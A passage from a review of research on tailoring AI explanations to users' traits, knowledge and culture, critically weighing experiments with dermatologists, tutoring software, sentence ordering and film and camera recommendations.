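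The result for AI knowledge is the most believable, since the relationship was nearly linear and makes obvious sense. The personality results need to be replicated in a new sample. Five personality traits and four measures of experience make 20 combinations, or 100 across the study's five outcomes. If the researchers tested them all, about five would look significant by chance. These interactions are also between two characteristics of the user rather than between a characteristic and an explanation. Everyone saw a SHAP chart with the model's prediction, so the study can't separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the prediction.

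As in Schaffer and colleagues' restaurant game, self-reported experience differed from tested knowledge. People who reported more experience with machine learning were more likely to write that they had leaned towards the model's opinion (correlations of about 0.3), although for these eight people that opinion was no more accurate than chance.

Khadar and colleagues blame the field's conflicting results mainly on poor measurement. They also note that traits have tended to matter when explanations teach people how a music recommender or tutoring system works, but not when they support a decision. The purpose of the explanation may account for this difference, but the studies also differ in many other ways. Khadar and colleagues want researchers to follow people's use of explanations over time, which could reveal changes that a single session misses.

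The two teams disagree more about what to do next than about the evidence. Random measurement error usually weakens correlations, so if poor measures had hidden strong relationships from Nimmo and colleagues, better measures should have revealed them. The linear results stayed weak, which somewhat supports Nimmo and colleagues. However, Khadar and colleagues did not test objective understanding, so the age result still needs to be replicated.

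### Need for cognition

Nimmo and colleagues did not measure need for cognition but thought it more promising, and some trials with tutoring systems have found that it matters. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) looked for its effects in a less familiar task. In the study, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications, with a small bonus for each right decision. One group had no AI help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one of four explanations: similar past applications, a SHAP chart, a rule or a set of counterfactuals. The model was right about five of the eight applications.

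The researchers expected people with a high need for cognition to make better decisions with explanations and to find the task easier, but found no significant difference in either. For accuracy, the p-value was 0.78, and by my calculation a gap of more than about six percentage points is unlikely. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important, followed by the explanation and then the information about the model's prediction.

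This experiment had most of what is needed to test whether different explanations suit different people, including several kinds of explanation, random assignment and a measured trait. But Cau and Spano report only the overall difference between people with high and low scores, which wouldn't show whether counterfactuals suited one group and SHAP charts the other. With about 48 people for each kind of explanation, and so only about 24 in each trait group, the study could have detected only a large interaction anyway.

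Earlier results on need for cognition were mixed. Cau and Spano describe a music experiment in which explanations raised confidence for people with a low need for cognition and lowered it for people with a high need. A follow-up found no effect of the trait on how people perceived the explanations. In the first experiment, listeners had to open the explanations themselves, while in the follow-up the explanations were always visible. Need for cognition might therefore predict who opens an explanation better than it predicts who benefits from one.

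Cau and Spano suggest that the trait matters less as tasks get harder. This would fit an experiment with difficult mazes, which also found no effect, but Cau and Spano proposed the explanation after seeing their results. An experiment with both easy and hard loan applications would be a worthwhile test of it.

### Dermatologists who trust technology

All of these participants were working outside their own field. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists, most of whom they recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist judged how likely 24 skin lesions were to be malignant, then saw a simulated AI's estimate and could change their answer. The estimate was wrong for five of the lesions.

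The dermatologists seldom changed their minds. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

Dermatologists who were generally more inclined to trust technology trusted this system more and followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. Each point on the five-point scale of trust in technology was associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in relative AI reliance and a fall of about 3 points in relative self-reliance. If the relationship is causal and every dermatologist had been one point more trusting, they would have corrected about 35 more of their own mistakes and abandoned about 17 more right answers across all 5,352 decisions. This net gain is small, and it could easily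 have been a loss with a less accurate AI.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and followed its advice less. But the advice improved accuracy about as much for dermatologists with up to five years' experience as for those with more. Need for cognition, enjoyment of technology and confidence in handling it predicted neither trust nor reliance.

The AI gave no reasons for its advice, so these results show who follows advice, not who needs an explanation. Küper and colleagues suggest that need for cognition might matter if the AI gave doctors reasons to consider. Cau and Spano gave people reasons and found no difference, although their participants knew little about loans.

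### Different levels of detail

Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022), in *Is More Always Better?*, did compare several versions of an explanation by trait, but with only 31 people. All were researchers or students with at least one scientific publication. A program worked out their interests from their publications, recommended tweets and offered three levels of explanation:

- The *basic* version linked the tweet to an interest by colour and gave a similarity score.
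- The *intermediate* version was a grid showing how closely each interest matched each keyword in the tweet.
- The *advanced* version was a diagram of the steps in the calculation.

Everyone rated the versions on seven qualities, such as satisfaction, trust and efficiency. The researchers also measured six traits, so there were 42 possible interactions between a trait and the level of detail. Six were significant, with p-values from 0.030 to 0.048. Chance alone would produce about two, and none of the six would survive a standard correction for 42 tests. The six also should not be counted as separate discoveries, because three involved the same trait, willingness to try new technology, and people who like an explanation probably rate it highly on several qualities at once.

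In what looks like a crossover, people unfamiliar with data visualisations trusted the advanced version most, while those familiar with them trusted the intermediate version most. However, this comparison splits 31 people into two groups, and Chatti and colleagues do not report whether each group trusted its top version significantly more than the others.

Participants' comments suggest that design flaws could explain some of the findings. Surprisingly, people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, were least satisfied with the advanced version. Its diagram used fixed example values instead of the reader's own data, and some of the text was too small to read. Of the 15 comments that criticised it, 12 came from this group. They may have read it more carefully, and a better diagram might have produced the opposite result.

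### Whose needs do the studies describe?

Like much of the research on recommender systems, some of these studies drew mainly on well-educated people. Everyone in Chatti and colleagues' study had published research, and about 69% of Khadar and colleagues' participants had completed some form of college education. The field also draws on a narrow range of countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers, published from 2012 to mid-2022, that tested explanations on people. Almost half did not report where participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had only participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, nine had only participants from other countries, and 11 had both.

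Peters and Carman found that 75 of those 107 papers contained at least one conclusion about "users" or "people" in general, though 63 of the 75 had only Western samples. In 94% of the full set of 206 papers, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results.

Psychology experiments give a specific reason to expect cultural differences. People in countries such as the United States tended to explain behaviour by internal causes, such as beliefs or character, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China gave more weight to roles, rules and circumstances. For example, the first group might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, and the second that she does so because looking after patients is her job. Many AI explanations are of the first kind and tell users what the system "thinks" or "knows". On the ward, an explanation based on the system's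 role might be: "This program's job is to pick out patients whose readings resemble those of people who later got worse."

None of the 206 papers compared people's responses to these two kinds of explanation, so the prediction comes from research on how people explain each other's behaviour and may not apply to software. Peters and Carman count feature attributions as inward-looking because they describe how the model reached its decision. But the features can be facts about the patient's circumstances, such as fast breathing and a need for extra oxygen, and a reader who prefers that sort of reason might be happy with them. Any cultural mismatch is probably greater when explanations are worded as the system's own thoughts.

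Even if cultures differ on average, nationality would be a crude basis for tailoring. Peters and Carman warn that people within a country vary widely and that dividing cultures into two kinds risks stereotyping people. They suggest measuring nationality, ethnic background, home language and individualist attitudes separately to see which best predicts how people respond.

### Health workers in rural India

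Differences in schooling may matter more than differences in how people explain behaviour. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) studied community health workers in rural India, who are usually local women with basic medical training. The workers studied knew little about AI and were fairly open to using it, but often assumed it could not be wrong, according to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a later paper on training such workers.

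In a second study, *If it is easy to understand then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed health workers who had tried a mock-up of an AI tool for predicting jaundice in newborns. The tool explained its predictions, but *We Are Tired of Explaining* reports that even simple charts led to widespread misinterpretation. Still, explanations might help health workers learn new skills and increase patients' trust in both the tools and the workers.

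The health workers also differed from most study participants in schooling, AI training and probably familiarity with charts, so this result may not be due to culture. More than half of the people with machine-learning experience in Kaur and colleagues' survey also misunderstood a chart's score axis. The belief that AI is infallible may be the more worrying difference. Someone who misreads a chart can still check the baby, but has little reason to if they believe the system is always right.

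Research on how to present explanations to people with low literacy is scarce. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective (2022)*, a literature review, found no studies on it. Spoken explanations in the local language are an obvious thing to try, but they would help only if listeners could understand the reasons as well as the language.

### Which traits recur?

The table compares the main results for characteristics examined in more than one of these studies. The studies measured different outcomes, so a result in the last column does not necessarily contradict the one beside it.

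| Characteristic | Predicted | Did not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Lower objective understanding (Nimmo and colleagues) | Trust, confidence or reliance (Khadar and colleagues) |
| Gender | Change in trust, in exploratory models (Khadar and colleagues) | Understanding, trust or engagement (Nimmo and colleagues) |
| Openness | Lower objective understanding (Nimmo and colleagues) | Any outcome on its own in linear models (Khadar and colleagues) |
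| Need for cognition | Satisfaction with different levels of detail (Chatti and colleagues) | Accuracy or effort (Cau and Spano); trust or reliance (Küper and colleagues) |
| Tendency to trust | Trust and reliance (Küper and colleagues) | Preferred level of detail (Chatti and colleagues) |

No demographic or personality trait predicted the same outcome in two of these studies. The tendency to trust technology is the best candidate for a recurring trait, because it also mattered in an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which lay people matched pictures to art periods. It seems to predict how readily people take advice from a machine. None of these studies tested whether trusting and sceptical people need different explanations, though a trusting doctor might benefit more from a warning about the model's common mistakes than from another reason to believe it.

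Only one of the studies tested participants' AI knowledge, but such knowledge has a clearer connection with explanations than age or personality does. Designers can also use the test results to decide what to change. If someone gets a question about SHAP values wrong, the system can explain what the bars mean, whereas a low openness score doesn't suggest any particular change.

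## Do tailored explanations improve understanding and learning?

Researchers who build tutoring software found in one experiment that some students never opened the explanations. That gave them a specific problem to address, so in the next experiment they changed how such students received the explanation. Few other teams have found a difference between users and then tested an explanation designed around it. Even fewer have tested what people learned from a tailored explanation instead of asking how they liked it.

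### Students who skip the reasons

The software teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. The algorithm crosses out options that cannot fit, and students watch it work on a diagram. The software compares each student's clicks with patterns found among 110 earlier students. If a student behaves like those who learned little, it offers a hint, such as a suggestion to reset the problem less often.

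*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that gave students hints, with a button that opened an explanation of each hint. The explanation had six pages, three on why the student had received the hint and three on how the program had calculated it. Of the 72 students, 25 did well enough to get no hints. Of the other 47, 30 could open explanations and 17 got only hints.

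The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that each student made. A student who scores 60 out of 100 before using the tutor and 80 afterwards has gained 20 of a possible 40 points, or 0.5. The 24 students who opened an explanation averaged 0.49, which was not significantly different from the 0.45 averaged by students without explanations. This comparison leaves out six students who could have opened an explanation but never opened one, though the group without explanations probably included similar students. Students who had read explanations did trust the hints more, find them more helpful and feel more willing to receive hints again.

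The researchers also tested 11 characteristics of the students, and three results stood out:

- Students with a higher need for cognition spent longer looking at the explanations. The average was 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual students ranged from under a second to more than two minutes.
- Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students tended to learn more without.
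- Good readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, and weaker readers found them more confusing.

The second result, a crossover between having an explanation and having none, would be a good reason to offer explanations to only some students, but the evidence for it is thin (p = 0.035). If none of the 11 characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 32% chance of at least one result that strong. The reading result is easier to explain, because the pages contained a lot of text. It suggests that shorter text or more pictures might help weaker readers, but the team has not yet tried either.

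### Opening the explanation automatically

Students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness are probably missing something useful if students low in the first trait ignore explanations and students low in the second learn from them. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reports an experiment with only these students, who had scored below the earlier group's median on both traits. The control group had the original button. For the other group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If a student closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a box described the value of reading it and asked whether they really wanted to leave. The researchers chose this limit because it was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent there in the first experiment.

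The content was the same for both groups, so the tailoring affected only the timing and a little persuasion.

| | Opened automatically | Behind a button |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 20 | 16 |
| Students who went past the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average attention per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The attention figures come from eye-tracking and cover 30 students, because the researchers lost some recordings and removed three outliers. They also removed one outlier from each group before comparing learning. Both differences were statistically significant. Students whose explanations opened automatically also rated their understanding of why they got hints higher.

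They also rated the explanations as somewhat more distracting and confusing, though these differences were not significant and the ratings were still favourable overall. The comparison is probably unfair to the automatic version, because only the seven students in the control group who chose to open an explanation rated it, while everyone in the other group did, including people who would never have opened one themselves.

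The difference in learning is suspiciously large, at 2.88 standard deviations. A randomly chosen student from the automatic group would outscore one from the button group about 98% of the time. By comparison, the expertise reversal effect involves differences of about half a standard deviation. The control group's gain of 0.2 is also well below the average of 0.45 for students who received no explanations in the first experiment. Students low in both traits may learn less from this tutor, or the 16 in this group may have been a weak sample. Either way, a repeat with more students would probably find a smaller effect.

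Reading the explanations may not have caused the learning. Bahel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 between attention and learning gain, but they pooled the two groups. One group both paid more attention and learned more, so a correlation would appear even if attention made no difference within either group. Two control students who spent unusually long on the hints on the later pages (171 and 227 seconds per hint) learned very little.

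Automatic opening seems to have done more than the confirmation box. Seven of the ten students who saw the box closed the explanation anyway, including four who had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier one. Students also lost interest in the first page. Almost everyone looked at it for at least five seconds the first time, but by the fourth hint nobody looked for much longer than that. A better system might stop opening the page automatically for students who no longer read it.

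The experiment shows that the design worked for the students it was meant for, but not that it should be reserved for them, because nobody with a high need for cognition or high conscientiousness received it. Three of the nine control students who never opened an explanation said they hadn't noticed the button, and opening explanations automatically would presumably help such students whatever their personality. If the design helps everyone, the tutor needs no personality test. If the first experiment's crossover is real, however, the design would make conscientious students learn less. Giving both versions to both kinds of student would show which is true. To tailor the design, the tutor would also need a way to identify the right students, since the researchers selected them with questionnaires in this experiment.

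### A reason to suit the student's attitude

In *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023) changed the explanation itself, though only by a sentence. Their tutor teaches probability through 12 problems. Before most of them, students choose whether to solve the problem alone, work on it with the tutor or read a worked solution. At important moments the tutor may suggest a different choice, and in one version it also gives a reason.

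The reason depended on the student's attitude to learning, which the tutor estimated from the student's behavior so far. The researchers had found three attitudes in the records of 127 earlier students: some wanted to learn as much as possible, some wanted to learn efficiently, and some hurried through and learned nothing. A classifier identified a student's attitude with 67% accuracy after one problem and 79% after two, so the tutor began tailoring with the third. It then updated its estimate before each new problem, since attitudes can change during a session.

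When a student asks for a worked solution but the tutor thinks they should solve the problem alone, the explanation depends on the student's goal. A student who wants to learn as much as possible is told that solving it will reinforce their knowledge, while one who wants to be efficient is told that the difficulty is just right and that they will learn more efficiently. The two sets of reasons sometimes overlap. In one sentence, the first kind of student is also told that reading the tutor's solution "will be more efficient".

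Students in an undergraduate computer science class used the tutor as a homework assignment. The table gives average scores on the test before the training and on comparable questions afterwards.

| | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with matched reasons | 39 | 73.1% | 81.4% |
| Suggestions without reasons | 56 | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| No suggestions | 49 | 75.3% | 76.3% |

Hostetter and colleagues found that students given matched reasons learned significantly more than either of the other groups, on a measure that adjusts for each student's starting score. The group with matched reasons did not spend more time on the problems. When the researchers added six much harder questions, the advantage over suggestions without reasons was still significant, but the advantage over no suggestions was borderline (p = 0.071).

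Reasons therefore seem to help, and they take almost no time to read. It is unknown whether matched reasons help more than ordinary ones, because no group received ordinary ones. An earlier version of the same tutor already displayed ordinary reasons to every student, such as that a worked example would save time or that solving a problem alone would improve learning. A fourth group that received those reasons would have allowed the study to test tailoring.

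The matched reasons may also not be faithful to how the tutor made its decisions. The tutor learned when to intervene from the records of 1,148 students, with the aim of raising test scores. An appeal to efficiency reflects what the student wants, and may have little to do with why the tutor made the suggestion. This matters less in a probability course than on a hospital ward, but the same method could easily be used to give each doctor whichever reason that doctor finds most persuasive.

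### Sentences in the reader's own order

In a more recent experiment, *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) made the comparison that both tutoring trials lack. They gave everyone the same six sentences about a recommendation and changed only the order, which they based on how each person had written about other things.

First, 122 people each wrote about four offers: an outdoor activity, a meal-kit delivery, a mobile phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Each offer came with six facts, always of the same six kinds: price, access or travel, core attributes (what the offer includes), experience conditions (what taking part would be like), availability, and usage conditions such as contract terms. Nobody had to rank the facts or say which mattered. Software then turned the four texts into an order as follows:

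1. Split each text into segments, mostly sentences, and score how similar in meaning each segment is to each fact. A score of at least 0.46 counts as a mention.
2. Give each mentioned fact a *salience*, which is its highest similarity score divided by the sum of those scores for all the facts mentioned. Facts that the person left out get zero.
3. Average the results over the four texts, with some rescaling so that each text counts equally, and sort the six kinds of fact from most to least salient.
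4. Find the two kinds of fact that the person most often mentioned together, and move the later one up so that it directly follows the earlier one.

For the last step, a language model identifies the facts in each segment. The score for a pair in one text is

segments that mention both facts / all segments.

If someone wrote five sentences about the outdoor activity and two of them mentioned both the price and the journey, that pair of facts would score 0.4 for that text. The program averages this score over the texts in which the person mentioned both facts, whether or not they appeared in the same sentence.

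In the paper's example, sorting by salience produces this order: price, core attributes, experience conditions, availability, usage conditions, access. The person's strongest pair is price and access, so the pairing step moves access from sixth place to second. For a concert, this person would learn what the ticket costs, then how to get there, and then what the musicians will play. The pairing step changed the order for only 28 of the 122 people, because for the others the two paired facts were already next to each other.

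In a later session, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each person saw one recommendation in each of four orders:

- their *own* order;
- *another person's* order, worked out in the same way;
- the *population's* order, worked out from the average of the other 121 people;
- a *language model's* order, chosen by the small model Mistral-7B, which received the person's own profile as well as the six sentences and the situation.

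Participants could read for as long as they liked. After the text disappeared, they said whether they would accept the recommendation, answered two multiple-choice questions, and rated the explanation. One question required them to recall a fact, and the other required them to combine at least two facts.

| | Own | Another person's | Population's | Language model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions correct | 86.5% | 66.0% | 63.9% | 73.0% |
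| Questions about one fact | 89.3% | 72.1% | 68.9% | 81.1% |
| Questions combining facts | 83.6% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 64.8% |
| Agreed that they had understood | 63.1% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 44.3% |
| Agreed that the order felt natural | 54.9% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| Would accept the recommendation | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.9% | 45.9% |

People understood significantly more with the order tailored to them than with any other. They also felt that they had understood more, so perceived and objective understanding rose together, unlike in Nimmo and colleagues' study of toxic comments. Acceptance of the concert recommendation didn't change significantly.

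### How far to trust the ordering result

The design is the best in this section. Everyone read the same words, so length, vocabulary and quality of writing can't explain the difference. Each person's order was also given to exactly one other person who spoke the same language. Much the same set of orders therefore appeared in both conditions, so the difference can't be explained by some orders being better than others. The conditions differed in whether readers got their own order or someone else's, which is the comparison a mismatch trial needs.

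The size of the effect is harder to believe. People spent around 40 seconds on six sentences totalling about 75 words, long enough to read them twice at an ordinary pace. Yet rearranging the sentences raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 86.5%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the low end of the confidence interval implies a rise to roughly 82%. But the orders were based on four short texts per person, and Munduku and Negre did not check the software's reading of those texts against human judgement. Errors in the profiles would normally make matching look less effective, so an effect this large from such rough profiles needs explaining.

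The experiment also gives no direct evidence of a mechanism. A familiar order might make the text easier to follow or easier to remember. Participants answered the questions after the text had disappeared, so the test can't separate the two. A benefit to memory may matter less to a doctor reading an alert, who would still have it on the screen.

No condition used an order that a competent writer had chosen for the particular recommendation. The population's order is the closest to a generic explanation because it was nearly the same for everyone, but it came from averaging rather than from anyone's judgement. In a pretest, 12 people gave an earlier version of the explanations full marks for clarity but only 2.21 out of 3 for both coherence and naturalness, so some of the orders may have been awkward to read. A person's own order could then beat a stranger's because its awkwardness was familiar,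 and still do no better than a well-edited paragraph.

The experiment also had two smaller limits. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited in lecture halls, on social media and in a group for doctoral students. The test had only eight questions, two for each recommendation, and the pattern did not hold for all four recommendations. For the concert, people got 78.3% right with the language model's order and 73.4% with their own, compared with about 90% or more with their own order for the other three. This exception could be chance, since each figure comes from only about 30 people, or a fixed personal order could suit some subjects badly.

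The poor record of learning styles is another reason for caution, but Munduku and Negre used what people did when they wrote, which may be a better guide than their stated preferences. They finished collecting data only on September 30, 2026, so other teams have had little time to repeat the experiment. A repeat that added a writer's order would be cheap to run and could change the case for tailoring more than another personality study would.

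### When one version suits both groups

Two experiments compared versions of explanations across groups of users and found less need to match explanations to users, though both relied on ratings. In Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), *I don't know anything about laptops!*, 251 people used a chatbot that helped them choose a laptop. The plainest version gave only specifications, such as 8–16 GB of RAM. Others added a category ("entry-level to mid-range"), a sentence on what RAM does, or both. Novices who saw the added sentences found the advice more helpful and felt they had learned more, but categories alone did not have this effect.

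Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone the fullest version, which would make a user model unnecessary. This is sensible for a laptop shop, where an expert can read a redundant sentence in a second or two. But each of the eight combinations of version and expertise had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest annoyance. It also did not test knowledge. Participants rated their own expertise, and the chatbot followed fixed rules, so its sentences explained laptops rather than how a learning model works.

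*An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* (2025) describes a trial in which engineers read explanations that a language model had adapted either to their own style or to the opposite one. Some engineers like to learn a process step by step, and others like to tinker. The step-by-step version improved 10 of the tinkerers' ratings of how inclusive the model was, and the tinkering version improved 11. Step-by-step learners were more critical of the tinkering version. If this pattern also held for understanding, the step-by-step version would be a reasonable default for everyone, and guessing people's styles would add very little.

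### Building on what the reader knows

Prior knowledge seems a firmer basis for tailoring than style, and some recent experiments have used it without sorting people into types. *Transferable XAI* (2026) describes explanations that relate a new prediction task to one the user has already learned. For example, a nurse who knew one ward's deterioration model might learn another ward's model through the differences between the two. In the experiment, participants remembered the factors behind the predictions better with these explanations than with separate explanations or none. However, all participants had learned the same first task, so the researchers could write one explanation for everyone, whereas a hospital would have to know which models each nurse had used.

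Teaching experiments have tailored examples to students' interests and backgrounds, with mixed results. In *Learning in Context* (2025), students who studied a personalised course module scored higher on a knowledge test than students who studied the standard version. Many described examples that related to their own lives or fields of study. Students interviewed for *Flawed but Memorable* (2026) found some personalised analogies easier to remember, but several preferred a plain technical explanation even when the analogy matched an interest they had named. One complained that an analogy drew a connection between the gym and recursion (a procedure that calls itself) where none existed. An analogy for a SHAP chart would carry the same risk, and a lay reader might not notice where it broke down.

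A conversation can adapt more finely, because a user's questions show what they haven't understood. There is little evidence so far that this improves understanding. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) presents a system that updates its estimate of a listener's expertise, attention, mental load and cooperativeness as it explains, but the researchers have tested it only on simulated listeners. In a pilot for *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants scored only 47–50% on understanding the model and 32–34% on identifying its errors, and the researchers say it is still unclear whether conversation helps.

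Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, may have found why conversation alone is not enough. They interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted to know something that an explanation did not cover, they often made up an answer without realising it. For instance, when they saw a curve of how the score would change with one input, they treated its shape as evidence of how important that input was. Neither a dashboard with more explanations nor a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart reliably corrected such mistakes, because people kept their first interpretation and added the new information to it.

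The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support, for both feature attributions and curves.

Xuan and colleagues' chatbot needs only the question a user has just asked, not their job, age or personality, so it could give the same correction to a data scientist and a patient who misread a chart in the same way. If most people make the same few mistakes, a fixed warning under the chart might prevent many of those mistakes with less work. The chatbot would then be most useful for mistakes the designer had not foreseen.

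## Do tailored explanations lead to better choices, or only to happier users?

People can understand an explanation well and still make a poor choice with it. Researchers can count correct decisions about loans or X-rays, but nobody knows whether a film suits someone until that person has watched it. Many studies of recommender systems therefore only ask people whether they liked the explanation or would follow the advice. In 2001, for example, Carenini and Moore found that people were more likely to pick a house when the arguments for it matched what they cared about, such as location. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), point out that this study could not easily check whether people would have liked the house after buying it. In their own four experiments, they compared people's opinions of films and cameras before and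 after those people learned more about the items.

### Rating an item twice

Bilgic and Mooney introduced the measure in an earlier study of book recommendations. A person reads an explanation and rates how much they expect to like the item, here from 1 to 7, then tries the item and rates it again. A small gap between the ratings means the explanation gave an accurate impression. Tintarev and Masthoff mainly use the size of the gap and ignore its direction, because otherwise one film overrated by two points and another underrated by two would give an average gap of zero.

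In this invented example, one person rates three films with the help of a vague explanation or a vivid one.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after watching | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Rating before, vague explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Rating before, vivid explanation | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1.33 |

The vague explanation has the smaller gap, although it doesn't help the person choose between the films. The vivid one exaggerates, but it would lead the person to the right choice, film C. Tintarev and Masthoff recognise this weakness in using the gap as a measure, since someone who gives a film the middle rating can never be wrong by more than three points, even if they are only guessing. Checking the correlation between the two sets of ratings as well, as Bilgic and Mooney did, helps.

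The measure also treats overrating and underrating as equally bad. In earlier work by the same researchers, people considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and minded overestimates most for expensive purchases.

### Four experiments with films and cameras

The participants were university staff and students. They told a program which features of a film or camera mattered to them and, for films, who their favourite actors and directors were. The program then showed them items picked at random, with one of three kinds of explanation:

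- A *bare* explanation described no features. It said whether the film was on a list of top films, or showed a bar chart of customers' ratings of the camera.
- A *general* explanation gave the film's genre and one other feature chosen at random. For cameras it always gave the price, brand and type.
- A *matched* explanation gave the genre and the feature that the person had called most important, such as the actors. For cameras it gave the person's three most important features.

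People could answer "no opinion" instead of giving a rating. In three of the experiments they read Amazon reviews as a substitute for trying the item, and in the last one they watched short films.

| Experiment | Explanation | Average gap | "No opinion" before trying | Rating of explanation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, reviews (46 people) | Bare | 1.38 | 8.8% | 2.38 |
| | General | 1.14 | 7.2% | 2.50 |
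| | Matched | 1.40 | 3.1% | 3.09 |
| Films, reviews, repeat (33 people) | Bare | – | 55.6% | – |
| | General | 0.96 | 4.3% | 2.72 |
| | Matched | 1.33 | 15.2% | 3.31 |
| Cameras, reviews (47 people) | Bare | 1.77 | 23.9% | 2.83 |
| | General | 1.14 | 16.7% | 2.38 |
| | Matched | 1.88 | 1.6% | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched (48 people) | Bare | 1.09 | 28.9% | 2.55 |
| | General | 1.78 | 7.0% | 3.51 |
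| | Matched | 1.69 | 11.4% | 3.21 |

In the original film experiment, people liked the matched explanations significantly more, but the gaps did not differ significantly. The comparison was also less clear because even the general explanations told people whether they liked the film's genre. The repeat experiment removed that information and the picture of the film's cover, and cut the number of films per person from ten to three. General explanations again had the smaller gap, though not significantly (p = 0.14). They also left people without an opinion significantly less often than matched explanations did (4.3% against 15.2%). The researchers left the bare explanations out of the main comparison because seven of the 12 people who received them dropped out or clicked through the experiment in under 90 seconds.

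The camera experiment provides the best evidence against tailoring. The gap was significantly larger with matched explanations than with general ones, yet people rated the matched explanations significantly higher. But people given general explanations declined to rate one camera in six, presumably the ones they found hardest to judge, while people given matched explanations rated nearly all the cameras. If each refusal counted as a gap of three points, the averages would be roughly 1.45 for general explanations and 1.90 for matched ones. If each counted as six points, the worst possible gap, the averages would be about equal. Tintarev and Masthoff considered both substitutions but rejected them as unrealistic and analysed refusals separately. The matched explanations probably gave people a less accurate impression of the cameras, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

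When people watched the films, the bare explanations had the smallest gap. This result is suspect because people given them often had no opinion or chose the middle rating. Counting each missing opinion as three points would reduce their advantage over the other two from about 0.6 or 0.7 points to about 0.2. Matched explanations had a slightly smaller gap than general ones here, but people liked them slightly less.

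Explanations of any kind did help people form an opinion. In the last experiment, people were also asked for a rating based on the title alone, and they had no opinion 35.6% of the time. After they read an explanation, this fell to 15.9%.

Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was "in most cases clearly detrimental to effectiveness", although it may make users more satisfied. "Clearly" seems too strong, because matched explanations had a significantly larger gap than general ones in only one of the four experiments, and the gap was smaller with matched explanations in the only experiment where people tried the item. Still, matching did not make people's impressions significantly more accurate in any of the four, and the camera experiment shows that people can prefer an explanation that misleads them more.

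### Why stated tastes may be a poor guide

Most people who received matched explanations in the original film experiment had chosen actors as the most important feature. But a favourite actor may have only a small part or perform badly. The problem was worse with short films, whose actors were mostly unknown. For cartoons, the explanations named the voice actors instead of familiar characters such as Bugs Bunny.

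The general camera explanations used the three features that came out on top overall when the researchers asked 11 university staff and photography club members which features mattered. Only 8% of the choices in the matched group were for that combination, so most people in that group asked for different information, and they ended up with a less accurate idea of the camera. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that people may not always know what information they need. This fits the electronics lesson described earlier, where students' preferences predicted the help they chose but not the help that worked.

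The way the researchers measured accuracy may also have made matching look less effective. A favourite actor's name could push a rating towards 7, and the measure penalises strong expectations more than moderate ones.

It is easier to see why people liked the matched explanations. In *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2008) describe a participant who had named Stanley Kubrick as a favourite director, then lost trust in the system when it showed one of his films with a general explanation that didn't mention him. A matched explanation would have avoided this, though knowing the director might not have helped the participant predict whether they would enjoy the film.

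All four experiments have limits that could hide a benefit of tailoring. The groups were small, with 14 to 17 people each in the original film experiment, and the explanations were only a few short sentences. Picking items at random tests explanations on bad films as well as good ones, but a real recommender mostly shows people things they are likely to enjoy. Reviews are also a doubtful substitute for experience. About 88% of the ratings in the camera reviews were good, so an explanation that made people overrate a camera could look accurate because the reviews were too positive as well.

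### What music listeners find persuasive

Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) studied preferences on a larger scale in *Personalized Explanations for Hybrid Recommender Systems*. They recommended artists to 198 users of the music site last.fm and explained the recommendations with up to seven kinds of reason. For instance, the artist might resemble one the user already played, be popular with a friend, or have millions of listeners. Users found reasons based on artists they already played more persuasive than reasons based on what friends or like-minded listeners enjoyed. They also found text more persuasive than three kinds of diagram.

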